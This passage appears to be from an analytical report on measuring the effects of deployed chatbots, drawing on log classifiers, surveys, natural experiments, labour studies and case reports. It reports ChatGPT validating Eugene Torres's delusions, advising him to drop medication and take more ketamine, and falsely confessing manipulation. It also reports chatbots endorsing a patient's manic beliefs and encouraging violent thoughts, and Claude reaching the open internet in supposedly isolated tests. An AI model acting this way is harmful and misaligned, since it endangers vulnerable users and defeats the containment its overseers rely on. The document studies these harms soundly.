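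With the numbers above, this gives the correct rate, (1.1335% − 1%) / (90% − 1%) = 0.15%. But the correction is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate were 0.9% instead of 1%, the same number of flags would imply that 0.26% of users showed the signs. To measure a false alarm rate of 1% to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations, but the main aim of these systems is to avoid having people read users' conversations. Companies could partly resolve this conflict by asking users for permission, though those who agree may not be typical.

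Comparing two classifiers takes less work, but they can flag similar numbers of messages while disagreeing about which ones are toxic. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran two tools for detecting toxic language on a large public collection of conversations. One flagged 8.1% of user messages and the other 6.1%, but only about 36% of the messages flagged by at least one tool were flagged by both. The researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged and found that most were toxic, so each tool was missing many cases.

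### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

Some researchers have looked for signs of influence as well as signs of distress. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could disempower someone:

- **Distorted beliefs.** Claude might confirm a user's belief that the government is following them.
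- **Distorted value judgements.** A user might let Claude decide whether their partner is a bad person.
- **Distorted actions.** A user might send messages that Claude wrote and that don't reflect what they want to say.

A small model first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type.

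Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two types were rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software made up about 40% of all conversations, so an average over all subjects greatly understates the risk in personal conversations.

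These ratings measure the potential for disempowerment, not whether harm occurred. Sharma and colleagues point out that a visit to the doctor also has disempowerment potential, because the patient depends on the doctor's knowledge and judgement. Someone who asks Claude to write a difficult message to their landlord may be better off for it. The scale also doesn't measure benefits, so a conversation in which Claude talked someone out of a conspiracy theory would get the same rating as one about a recipe.

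The team therefore also searched for signs that people had been affected. It found that users had adopted a false belief and acted on it in 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 720 of the 1.5 million. In 0.018%, or about 270, users had taken an action that seemed to conflict with their own values. Some had sent a message Claude wrote and then come back to say "I regretted it instantly". These figures are closer to evidence of harm than anything in OpenAI's estimates, but they don't show what the users would have believed or done without Claude.

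Sharma and colleagues think the figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may not return to say so. That is plausible, but false alarms could make the figures too high. For an outcome that appears in one conversation in 2,000, even a small rate of false alarms could produce most of the cases. Human raters and the main classifier were within one severity level of each other over 95% of the time, but a classifier that called every conversation mild would also be within one level on all but the severe ones.

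### What users liked

Claude's users can rate conversations with a thumbs up or down, and Anthropic keeps rated conversations longer than others. The team analysed more than 500,000 of them. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a thumbs up more often than average. So did those in which the user had actually adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false. Ratings were below average when users had acted against their own values, since the signs of this often included regret.

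This fits what happened with GPT-4o in April 2025, when users liked an update that flattered them. It doesn't prove that people prefer to be misled, because nobody showed the same users a better reply for comparison. The team also tested whether a model trained on human preferences would favour disempowering replies, using 360 artificial prompts, and found that it neither favoured nor discouraged them much.

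In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the models may not have caused it. As models improve, users may rate fewer ordinary conversations because they have fewer mistakes to complain about. For example, if 100 of 10,000 rated conversations have disempowerment potential, the rate is 1%. If users then rate half as many of the other conversations, the same 100 will make up about 2% of the total, even though the model disempowers people no more often than before.

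### Linking conversations to surveys

Researchers can learn more from logs by also asking the users themselves. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, which studied ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a feature that lets people talk to the chatbot aloud. Each day, they added the mode's 1,000 heaviest users to a group of "power users", whom they continued to follow. They also picked ordinary voice users at random for comparison. They then used 25 classifiers to search over 3 million conversations for emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

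Most power users rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people in it showed a given sign in more than half of their conversations. The 32.1 replies per 100,000 in which GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional dependence may therefore have gone disproportionately to a small group. The overall share of messages wouldn't reveal such a concentration, so a company should also report how the messages are spread among users, which it can do without identifying anyone.

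The team ran a short survey and linked the 4,076 responses to the users' accounts. People who agreed that ChatGPT was a friend also showed more emotional signs in their conversations. This agreement between two different methods supports the classifiers. However, only about 400 people had both answered the survey and held enough conversations in English for this comparison. The survey also appeared only on the website, so it would have missed people who used ChatGPT only on a phone, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on phones.

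Phang and colleagues followed the same people for three months and found that emotional signs mostly stayed level or declined, but increased for a small group. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something else in these people's lives had caused the increase. A survey asking about recent events, such as a bereavement or a break-up, could have helped.

The same paper shows how logs can mislead about cause and effect. In an early sample of almost 400,000 conversations, most emotional signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. But in the four-week trial with MIT, which randomly assigned people to text or voice, emotional signs were more common in conversations with the text version of the chatbot than with either voice version. The difference in the early sample probably arose because people choose voice for different kinds of conversation and use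 text for most of their work.

Companies could also link conversations to records of what happened to people later. Chatterji and colleagues have shown one way to do this while protecting privacy. They compared ChatGPT use by about 130,000 people with public information about their jobs and education. They did this in a secure system that kept OpenAI and its data partner from seeing each other's individual records and released results only for groups of at least 100 people. With users' consent, a similar system could link conversations to school results or hospital admissions, though it would work better for common outcomes than for rare ones. If one in 10,000 people were admitted to hospital with a psychiatric emergency, there would be about 13 among 130,000 users, too few for the system to release a result.

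### Who can check the figures

Almost all of these findings come from companies studying their own products. The companies decide what to count, write the instructions for the classifiers and choose what to publish. OpenAI publishes only aggregate usage data, which anyone can reuse (OpenAI, *Download data and methodology*, 2026). Outsiders can recalculate percentages from this data but can't count anything new or check whether the classifier labelled the messages correctly.

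Outside researchers often use WildChat instead. Its creators offered free access to ChatGPT's models through a public website to people who agreed to share their conversations. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), for example, uses a sample of 100,000 of these conversations.

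WildChat's users, though, wanted free access and didn't mind strangers reading their conversations, so they are probably not typical of chatbot users. In a sample of its English conversations, 62% fell into a single category for assistance and creative writing. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat overrepresents expert users and contains many near-identical requests that seem to come from automated programs. Chatterji and colleagues used WildChat to compare the classifiers behind OpenAI's own figures with human judgement, but a classifier that works well on WildChat may make different mistakes on ordinary ChatGPT messages.

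Publishing more conversations would help researchers but put users' privacy at risk. The WildChat team removed names, phone numbers and similar details, but a combination of facts, such as a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job, can still identify someone. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) argues that removing obvious identifying details is not enough, and that data holders must also limit how much they collect and who can access it. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tests whether models can predict personal characteristics from ChatGPT conversations after such details have been removed.

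A better option may be to let outside researchers have conversations analysed without reading them. Sharma and colleagues published their classification instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on their own conversations. An independent researcher could also write new instructions, have a company run them, and receive only the totals. To trust the results, the researcher would still need some way to check the classifier, perhaps on conversations that users had agreed to share.

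### Monitoring after release

There is broad agreement that developers should keep measuring a model's effects after release, but much less on how. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025, with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. The resulting report, by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, divides monitoring into six kinds:

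| Kind of monitoring | Question |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Is the service reliable? |
| Human factors | Is it transparent and of good quality for the people who use it? |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? |

The first two resemble the monitoring that software companies have done for years. The consequences of a chatbot mostly fall under human factors and large-scale impacts, where the report lists unsolved problems such as capturing how people and AI systems influence each other, and measuring benefits. According to the report, organisations also share too little information about data and incidents. The report catalogues problems but doesn't provide a standard that a developer could follow. It leaves out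 measurements of society as a whole, such as economic trends, so it covers only part of what a release can change.

Outsiders can do some monitoring without access to logs. For instance, a research group could send the same 1,000 test conversations to a public chatbot every week and count the bad replies. If the count rose from 10 to 30, the increase would probably not be due to chance, and the group could warn users within days. Regular tests for flattery might have caught the flattery in the GPT-4o update. Regular testing would also show when a company had fixed a problem or made its model more helpful.

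These tests, like the difficult prompts that developers use before release, measure q(c), the probability of a bad reply in a given situation, but not f(c), how often that situation occurs. If the group found that the chatbot had started to encourage reckless business plans, only the company could find out how many people had recently shown it such a plan.

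## Comparing populations with and without access

A chatbot company's records cover only the people who use its product, so they can't show how those people would have fared without it. Sometimes an outside event makes the comparison possible, such as when a government blocks a chatbot that stays available in neighbouring countries, or an employer gives it to one team months before another. Economists call this a natural experiment. The event, rather than random assignment, separates people with access from those without, ideally for reasons unrelated to the outcome.

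Suppose a health service gives a symptom chatbot to people in its northern region but not in its southern region. Monthly doctor visits per 1,000 people then change as follows.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| North (chatbot) | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| South (no chatbot) | 80 | 86 | +6 |

The chatbot appears to have caused 10 extra visits if we look only at the change in the north, and 24 if we compare the two regions afterwards. Difference-in-differences subtracts the south's change from the north's, which gives 10 − 6 = 4. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the regions, such as an older population in the north, and of any change that affected both equally, such as a bad flu season.

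The method assumes that visits in the north would also have risen by 6 without the chatbot. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption, and they can't test it directly because they can't observe what would have happened in the north without the chatbot. They can check whether visits in the two regions moved together in earlier months. They can also run a placebo test, in which they repeat the analysis with a false, earlier start date for the chatbot and check that the estimated effect is close to zero. Neither check would reveal that a new clinic opened in the north in the same month as the chatbot. The estimate also depends on whether researchers assume the same absolute rise or the same percentage rise in both regions. Visits in the south rose by 7.5%, and the same percentage rise would have brought the north to 107.5 without the chatbot, leaving an effect of only 2.5.

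### A gradual rollout at work

Employers often introduce software in stages, so staff who don't have it yet can serve as a comparison group. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond used such a rollout in *Generative AI at Work* to study an AI assistant that advised customer-service agents during conversations. The assistant raised the number of issues an agent resolved per hour by about 14% on average, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Another review, *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), reports that the study covered 5,179 agents, that customers' mood improved, and that fewer agents left.

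Newer and less skilled agents gained most, and the most skilled gained little. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that the less skilled also began to communicate more like the highly skilled, so the assistant may have spread the habits of the best agents. A company whose staff are mostly veterans should expect a gain of less than 14%. The study is good evidence about a tool for one kind of work, whose output a company can count, but much weaker evidence about a general chatbot.

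Staggered rollouts can make a tool look less useful than it is if its benefit grows with practice. Suppose one team gets the tool early and is still improving because of it when a second team receives it. An analyst who uses the first team as the comparison will subtract that improvement from the second team's gains. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, argue that a sudden loss of access gives a cleaner estimate, because it happens to everyone at once and nobody chooses the timing.

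### Four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban in late April. Two teams used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code, and came to opposite conclusions about beginners.

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
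| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Less experienced developers | Produced more without ChatGPT | Produced less without ChatGPT |

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, found that Italy's ban on ChatGPT had no significant effect on developers' overall output. But in the first two working days of the ban, less experienced developers were about 10% more likely to produce any output, and over the four days studied, project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Experienced developers closed fewer reported issues. Beginners may have done better without ChatGPT because they couldn't spot its mistakes. The paper cites a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were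 wrong. If that is the explanation, the result is specific to ChatGPT as it was in early 2023 and probably wouldn't hold for current models.

The main finding also changed between versions. An earlier draft, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that Italian developers released less software in the first two business days after the ban and then quickly recovered. The draft counted software releases, while the later paper on the same ban used a broader set of measures and divided developers by experience. Over so short a period, the choice of measures and groups can determine what a study appears to show.

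Over the longer period, Bonabi and colleagues found that losing ChatGPT cut developers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. Less experienced developers lost the most productivity. When access returned, activity such as reviewing and discussing other people's code rose by 9.6%. This study deserves more weight as a guide to lasting consequences, because software projects take weeks and the gain for beginners in the other study was already shrinking within days. But a longer window leaves more room for unrelated events, such as the 25 April public holiday in Italy and Portugal, which France does not have.

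Many Italians kept using ChatGPT despite the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden jump in searches for virtual private networks and in the use of Tor, both of which hide a user's location. Other AI tools, including GitHub Copilot, also stayed available. Workarounds usually make a ban's effect look smaller than the effect of losing access. If 30% of Italian developers used ChatGPT and a third of them got round the ban, only 20% of developers would have lost access, and an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of 32% among them. That seems implausibly large, so either more developers relied on ChatGPT than this example assumes or something else contributed to the fall. Bonabi and colleagues checked for workarounds and concluded that they were unlikely to have affected the results much.

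Like the randomised block on AI assistants, the ban measures the effect of losing a tool rather than gaining one. People have to change habits they formed around it, and some spend time trying to regain access.

### The questions people stopped asking

Natural experiments can also reveal effects on people who never use a chatbot. Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer one another's questions and anyone can read the answers. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023), by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, compared its weekly posts with those on four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were its Russian and Chinese counterparts, in countries where ChatGPT was not available, and two were about mathematics. After ChatGPT's release, posting on Stack Overflow fell by 15.6% relative to the other sites.

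The comparison sites are needed because activity on a website can decline for many reasons. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) only counted answers before and after ChatGPT's release and found 22% fewer. That drop may include a decline that would have happened without ChatGPT. However, if ChatGPT also drew some people away from the comparison sites, the 15.6% estimate is too low.

When a programmer asks ChatGPT about an error message, the answer is private. On Stack Overflow, the same answer could have helped thousands of other people for years. It could also have helped train later models, which learned much of their programming from the site. OpenAI arranged to use Stack Overflow's content in 2024, but such an agreement can't supply answers that nobody writes. Hardt's result that fresh human text keeps retrained models close to the human distribution depends on people continuing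 to produce that text.

How much the public has lost depends on which questions disappeared. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) examined questions from 2020 to 2025 and found that the decline was concentrated in easier topics and those with plenty of existing material, while questions on harder and less common topics fell less. This is fairly reassuring, since another question on a well-covered topic adds little. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) likewise cites evidence that the remaining questions are longer and harder.

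The drop in the number of people answering questions is more worrying. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) counted 7,308 people who had answered questions before ChatGPT's release. Of these, 4,506 gave no answers afterwards, and only 611 new people started. Volunteers always drift away from forums, so ChatGPT didn't cause all of these departures. But beginners may learn to answer hard questions by answering easy ones, in which case the effect of losing easy questions would take years to show.

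### Danish adopters and young Americans

The largest natural experiment is the arrival of chatbots in the job market, and two prominent studies of it seem to disagree.

| | Denmark | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Surveys of 25,000 workers, linked to official records | Payroll records of 3.5–5 million employees a month |
| Comparison | Workers and workplaces that took up chatbots, and those that did not | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations |
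| Data end | December 2024 | June 2026 |
| Main result | No average effect above 2% on earnings or hours | A 19% employment shortfall in exposed occupations |

An occupation is "exposed" if a language model could greatly speed up many of its tasks, as in software development or customer support. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) studied eleven exposed occupations in Denmark. Chatbot users whose employers encouraged chatbot use earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, but they had already earned that much more before ChatGPT existed. After subtracting earlier differences, the study found no effect on pay or hours, even among people who used chatbots daily or said they saved over an hour a day. However, many users had taken on new tasks, and users were more likely than non-users to have moved to a new occupation.

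*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89/110 ≈ 0.81). The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the paper found no sign of widespread job losses. Employers mainly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more.

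The studies conflict less than they seem to. Humlum and Vestergaard also found that young people's employment had fallen in several exposed Danish occupations, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Their figures imply that chatbot use at these workplaces could explain at most about a quarter of the fall in young workers' share of employment. The Danish data also end 18 months earlier, before AI agents could do many longer software tasks, so they provide little evidence about the effect of current models.

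Like an A/B test, the Danish comparison can miss spillover. If agencies that use chatbots cut their prices and competition pushes down every copywriter's pay, users and non-users lose equally. Economists call this the missing intercept. A firm that stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to replace them would also count as a non-adopter if it hasn't adopted AI yet. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that exposed occupations kept a steady 20% of all Danish hours and earnings, and that 99.5% of non-users said chatbots hadn't affected their pay. The steady share is the better evidence, because the survey covered only people who had jobs in these occupations and missed those who had failed to get one.

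The American method can pick up effects on firms that have not adopted AI, but it can also pick up anything else that affected exposed occupations after 2022. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) attribute the decline in these occupations to interest rates. Both are economists at Google, which has an interest in the answer, but their evidence on timing is strong. Job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, when US interest rates began to rise and more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. They also doubt that companies could have reorganised around a new and unreliable chatbot by mid-2023, when almost half of the decline in two prominent occupations had already happened.

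They also give a simple reason why a general hiring slowdown would look like a problem specific to the young. If an occupation had equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 and all hiring stopped for a year, everyone would get a year older and nobody new would arrive at 22, so the group aged 22 to 25 would shrink by a quarter. Older groups would stay the same size because younger colleagues would move up into them. That the losses are concentrated among the young is therefore weak evidence that AI caused them.

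Interest rates explain later changes less well. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after rates peaked, and that it appears mainly where people use AI to automate tasks. *You’re (not) Hired* (2026), a US Census Bureau paper by Tucker, uses official records and finds that young workers' employment in the most exposed industries fell 12% over ten quarters. It attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

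Earlier recessions offer another test. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, take the gap between exposed and other industries for young workers and subtract the same gap for older ones. The relative decline for young workers was about 16% in the recent period, compared with 15% around the 2001 recession and 18% around that of 2008–09. Chatbots could not have caused the earlier declines. However, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, which doesn't seem to have happened this time.

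Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) found no comparable decline among young private-sector workers in Norway up to February 2026, though the estimate was imprecise. In an American study of 285,000 firms, described in ProMarket, junior employment fell sharply at those that adopted generative AI, contrary to the Danish result. Humlum and Vestergaard question the American study's measure of adoption, which relies on job advertisements that mention AI skills.

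Studies that find no effect may also be too imprecise to detect one. In surveys, American workers reported that generative AI saved them between 1.4% and 2.2% of their working hours. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) considered the extreme case in which employers had turned all of that saved time into job cuts. Under their assumptions, neither of the two main US employment comparisons they re-estimated could rule out job losses that large.

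Young Americans in occupations exposed to AI have fallen behind, and AI has probably contributed since 2025. How much is unknown, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their figures are not causal estimates. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys.

### Outages and withdrawals

A chatbot outage cuts off access without warning, even for people who would never volunteer to give it up. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, could recruit only people willing to go without AI for $40 a week for their randomised block on AI assistants.

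Most outages are too short to show what a tool contributes over a year. Suppose an office normally finishes 100 reports a day. During a one-day outage it finishes 90, and the next day it catches up by finishing 110. A study of the first day would show a 10% loss, although the office lost nothing over the two days. Short outages are more useful for studying how people work around a missing tool.

Withdrawing a single model while others remain available comes closest to measuring what a developer needs to know, which is the counterfactual effect of one release. Anthropic's suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted nearly three weeks, and its users could switch to other models. Any fall in their output, compared with that of people who had never used Fable 5, would estimate what the model added to the alternatives. The comparison would still need care, because people who adopt a new model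 in its first days are unusual, and these users had little time to get used to it.

The effects of withdrawing access are harder to interpret when users are attached to the product. In February 2023, the company behind the companion app Replika removed erotic role play. Since the change affected the whole app, a researcher would have to compare its users with those of another companion app. Even then, distress after the change would show only that losing the feature hurt users.

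Work is easier to study in these ways than health or learning, because code and payroll records include dates and places. A pupil's exam result reflects years of study, so a few days without a chatbot would hardly change it. A ban long enough to affect results would probably coincide with changes in teaching, which could also affect them.

### When nobody is left to compare

Natural experiments become harder to find as chatbots spread. By late 2024, even among Danish workers in exposed occupations whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% had used one at work. Where employers encouraged chatbots, supplied them and trained people to use them, the figure was 93%. The remaining 7% are a poor guide to how the others would have fared without chatbots, since they may avoid them for reasons that also affect their careers. Researchers can compare heavy users with light users instead,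 but the outcomes of those two groups are even less likely to have moved in parallel without chatbots.

Most of these estimates also cover the effects of a whole technology rather than a single model. The American employment gap built up over three and a half years, during which many companies released many models. Even if AI caused all of it, a developer couldn't work out how much its next model would add. Withholding that model would also leave employers with all the earlier ones.

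A developer could create a better comparison itself by randomly choosing half of its business customers to receive a new model three months before the rest, then comparing the two groups' hiring and output. The difference would show the effect of that release alone, because both groups would have the same older models. However, three months would be too short to detect stalled careers.

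## Case reports, incident records and surveys

Comparisons between populations measure averages, which can hide a few people whom a chatbot has badly harmed or greatly helped. These people usually come to light one at a time, through a newspaper, a doctor or a court. A single well-documented case can prove that an outcome is possible, but it can't show how often it happens. For example, if a developer believes that its safeguards stop a chatbot from telling people to change their medication, one genuine transcript of the chatbot doing so can prove the developer wrong. A case can also show how the outcome came about, including what the chatbot wrote, what the person did next and where somebody could have stepped in.

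### Eugene Torres

The New York Times' *They Asked an A.I. Chatbot Questions. The Answers Sent Them Spiraling* (2025) describes one of the best-documented cases. Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT since 2024 for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025, soon after a difficult break-up, he asked it about the idea that people live in a computer simulation. ChatGPT replied that many people sense something staged about reality, and asked whether he had ever felt this. Its replies grew longer and more rapturous, and within about a week he believed he was trapped in a false universe.

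Torres asked how to escape and told ChatGPT which drugs he was taking. It told him to give up his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, to take more ketamine (an anaesthetic that can make people feel detached from reality) and to have little contact with other people. He did all of this, though he kept going to work. He said he spent up to 16 hours a day talking to the chatbot. About five days in, he wrote that a message had told him to get mental help and then disappeared, and ChatGPT explained the message away.

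Torres began to doubt ChatGPT when its ideas for raising the $20 he needed for his subscription failed. When he confronted it, it replied that it had manipulated him and 12 other people, and that he should alert OpenAI and the press. He believed this as well. A computer scientist who studies chatbots told the newspaper that the confession was just more sycophancy. It is not evidence that ChatGPT had a plan. When the article appeared, Torres thought he was in contact with a sentient AI.

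The transcript of that week runs to more than 2,000 pages, so there is little doubt about what ChatGPT wrote. The evidence about Torres himself is weaker. The newspaper cites him and his mother for the statement that he had no relevant history of mental illness, but Chandra and colleagues, who use his case to introduce their Bayesian account of delusion, present it as fact. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports that his delusion lifted, but leaves out the belief that replaced it. People tend to drop qualifications when they retell cases, so the earliest detailed account is worth checking.

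The technology blogger Gruber (2025) also disputes the cause, objecting that the article shows ChatGPT feeding Torres's delusions but offers no evidence that it caused them. This is a fair point about how the delusions began, since the break-up, lost sleep or the ketamine he was already taking might have led to a crisis anyway. It is less convincing about what happened next, because Torres would probably not have made the same changes to his medication that week without ChatGPT's advice. Worsening an illness is still a consequence of release, even if the illness would have started without the chatbot.

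OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o can't be the whole explanation either. The company had withdrawn the update by the end of April, and the newspaper found similar experiences both before and after it.

### What doctors and courts can add

A psychiatrist can rule out some explanations for a user's symptoms that a journalist can't. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties who began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and later discussed deeply personal matters with it. Over eight weeks he developed severe mania. He became convinced that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from US tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. The man had no personal or family history of mental illness and had no history of drug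 use, and a physical examination found nothing wrong. Seven months after leaving hospital he had no symptoms and was working full time.

This is better evidence about cause than the Torres case, but two other explanations are still possible. Mania often first appears in early adulthood, so the timing could be a coincidence. Mania also makes people talk more, sleep less and throw themselves into projects, so the early stages of the illness could have caused some of the heavy chatbot use. Doctors often check whether a drug has caused a symptom by stopping the drug and seeing whether the symptom goes away. We can learn little from this test here, because the man was also treated in hospital.

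Østergaard notes that the medical literature contains few reports of such delusions, even in people who were already ill. A review of hospital records could find more cases and would also show how many patients the hospital had treated. But a patient's notes will mention a chatbot only if the patient brings it up or somebody asks. Doctors have probably begun to ask more often since the subject reached the news.

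Lawsuits are harder to use as evidence because a complaint presents only one side and is not a finding that a chatbot caused a death. The complaint in Raine v. OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT contributed to a teenager's suicide. *EUDAIMONIA* summarises the complaint as saying that he first used ChatGPT for homework, then began to confide in it, and eventually asked it for help in ending his life. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), an August report from a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, counts five wrongful-death suits against OpenAI as of November 2025. It also lists a March 2026 suit alleging that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide.

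A lawsuit can uncover evidence that researchers would not otherwise get, since a court can order a company to hand over conversations and internal documents. But if the two sides settle, much of this may stay private and nobody rules on the cause. Even a verdict against a company would concern only one person. American civil courts generally require only that a claim be more likely true than not, a lower standard than most scientists would accept.

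### Hundreds of cases out of how many?

The Human Line Project, a support group for people affected by chatbot delusions, has gathered the best-known collection of cases. Chandra and colleagues cite a count of almost 300, and separately link such delusions to at least 14 deaths. In March 2026, according to a *Guardian* article quoted by Irish Tech News, the group's stories came from 22 countries and included 15 suicides, 90 hospitalisations and six arrests. By May the count had reached 414, according to Audience Intelligence, which attributes the figure to a BBC investigation. People brought these cases to the group, and nobody has established that a chatbot caused each one.

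The rise from almost 300 to 414 could mean that chatbots were harming more people, or that more people had heard of the group. Michigan Public (2026) describes a man who contacted the group after reading a newspaper article about one of its founders. In another case from the *New York Times* article, a man told a friend about his wife's delusions, and the friend's Reddit post about them drew many similar stories, mostly about experiences that predated the post.

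To turn a count into a risk, an analyst needs to know how many people could have had the experience. It would also help to know how many cases would occur by coincidence. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people have a first psychotic episode each year, whether or not they use chatbots. Among 800 million users, that would be 160,000 people. If one in 100 of them happened to be using a chatbot heavily at the time, there would be 1,600 cases a year that looked like delusions caused by a chatbot, almost four times the group's total of 414. On the other hand, most people who are harmed have probably never heard of the group. If only one in 100 contacts it, 414 cases would represent about 41,000 people. The count alone is compatible with both possibilities. The transcripts are more informative, because coincidence can't explain why a chatbot endorsed a delusion.

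The psychiatrist Joseph Pierre, in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, considers such cases rare and more likely in people who are already ill, though they also occur in others, typically after very long use. This seems plausible, but "rare" is a judgement, because the number of users from which the cases came is unknown.

Adding up cases from different collections introduces further error, because the same people often appear in several. JCOTS notes that the *New York Times* documented over 50 cases of psychological crisis within a year, and some of those people may also be among the Human Line Project's cases. Futurism reports that many of the chat logs in recent studies came from the project. In those studies, chatbots encouraged or assisted violent thoughts in 33.3% of cases where users expressed them. The project is a support group, which attracts people whose conversations went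 badly, so the rate for other users could be much lower.

Incident databases can also undercount. The AI Incident Database's *Eugene Torres* page lists his case under incident 1106, along with those of a man killed by police, a woman arrested for domestic violence and several people committed to psychiatric hospitals, so a researcher counting incidents would count them all as one. The same entry lists the arrested woman's husband among those harmed, which is useful because most other kinds of evidence leave out people who never used the chatbot.

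### Borrowing from drug safety

Drug regulators have the same problem. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects, but most side effects go unreported and regulators often don't know exactly how many people took the drug. One method they use is the reporting odds ratio, which compares the mix of complaints about one product with the mix about others. Suppose a regulator has received 1,000 complaints about chatbots:

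| | Reports of delusions | Other reports |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 40 | 160 |
| All other chatbots | 60 | 740 |

The reporting odds ratio is

ROR = (40 / 160) / (60 / 740) ≈ 3.1

For Chatbot A, there is one report of delusions for every four other reports. For the rest, there is one for every twelve or so. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the regulator can calculate a 95% interval on a logarithmic scale:

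ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/40 + 1/160 + 1/60 + 1/740)

This gives a range from about 2.0 to 4.8, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance and would justify looking into Chatbot A more closely. The table counts complaints, not users, so the same complaints would give a ratio of 3.1 whether Chatbot A had one million users or 100 million. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that Chatbot A's users are three times as likely to become deluded.

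Publicity can inflate the ratio. If a newspaper story about delusions among Chatbot A's users prompts 40 more of them to report old experiences, the ratio doubles to 6.2 even though the chatbot is no more dangerous. If the story is about chatbots in general and doubles the reports of delusions for all of them, the ratio stays at 3.1. This is the ratio's main advantage over a simple count, which would have doubled. Unrelated complaints can also hide a real problem. If Chatbot A raises its price and 200 users complain, its other reports rise to 360 and the ratio falls to about 1.4, which chance could easily explain.

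Applying this to chatbots would require a collection of complaints about many products and kinds of problem. JCOTS found that incident reporting for commercial chatbots is lacking. The Human Line Project's records don't provide such a collection because they cover only one kind of case, so the right-hand column of the table is empty. A reporting system would also miss almost all benefits, since few people would file a report because a chatbot had persuaded them to see a doctor.

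A developer has a better denominator for its own systems. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during tests meant to be isolated. It found four cases in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million. But all four came from tests built by the same outside partner, so the risk was much higher in those tests and probably close to zero in most of the other transcripts. Even a precise denominator is misleading if it includes many conversations in which the failure could not have happened.

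### Eighty-one days

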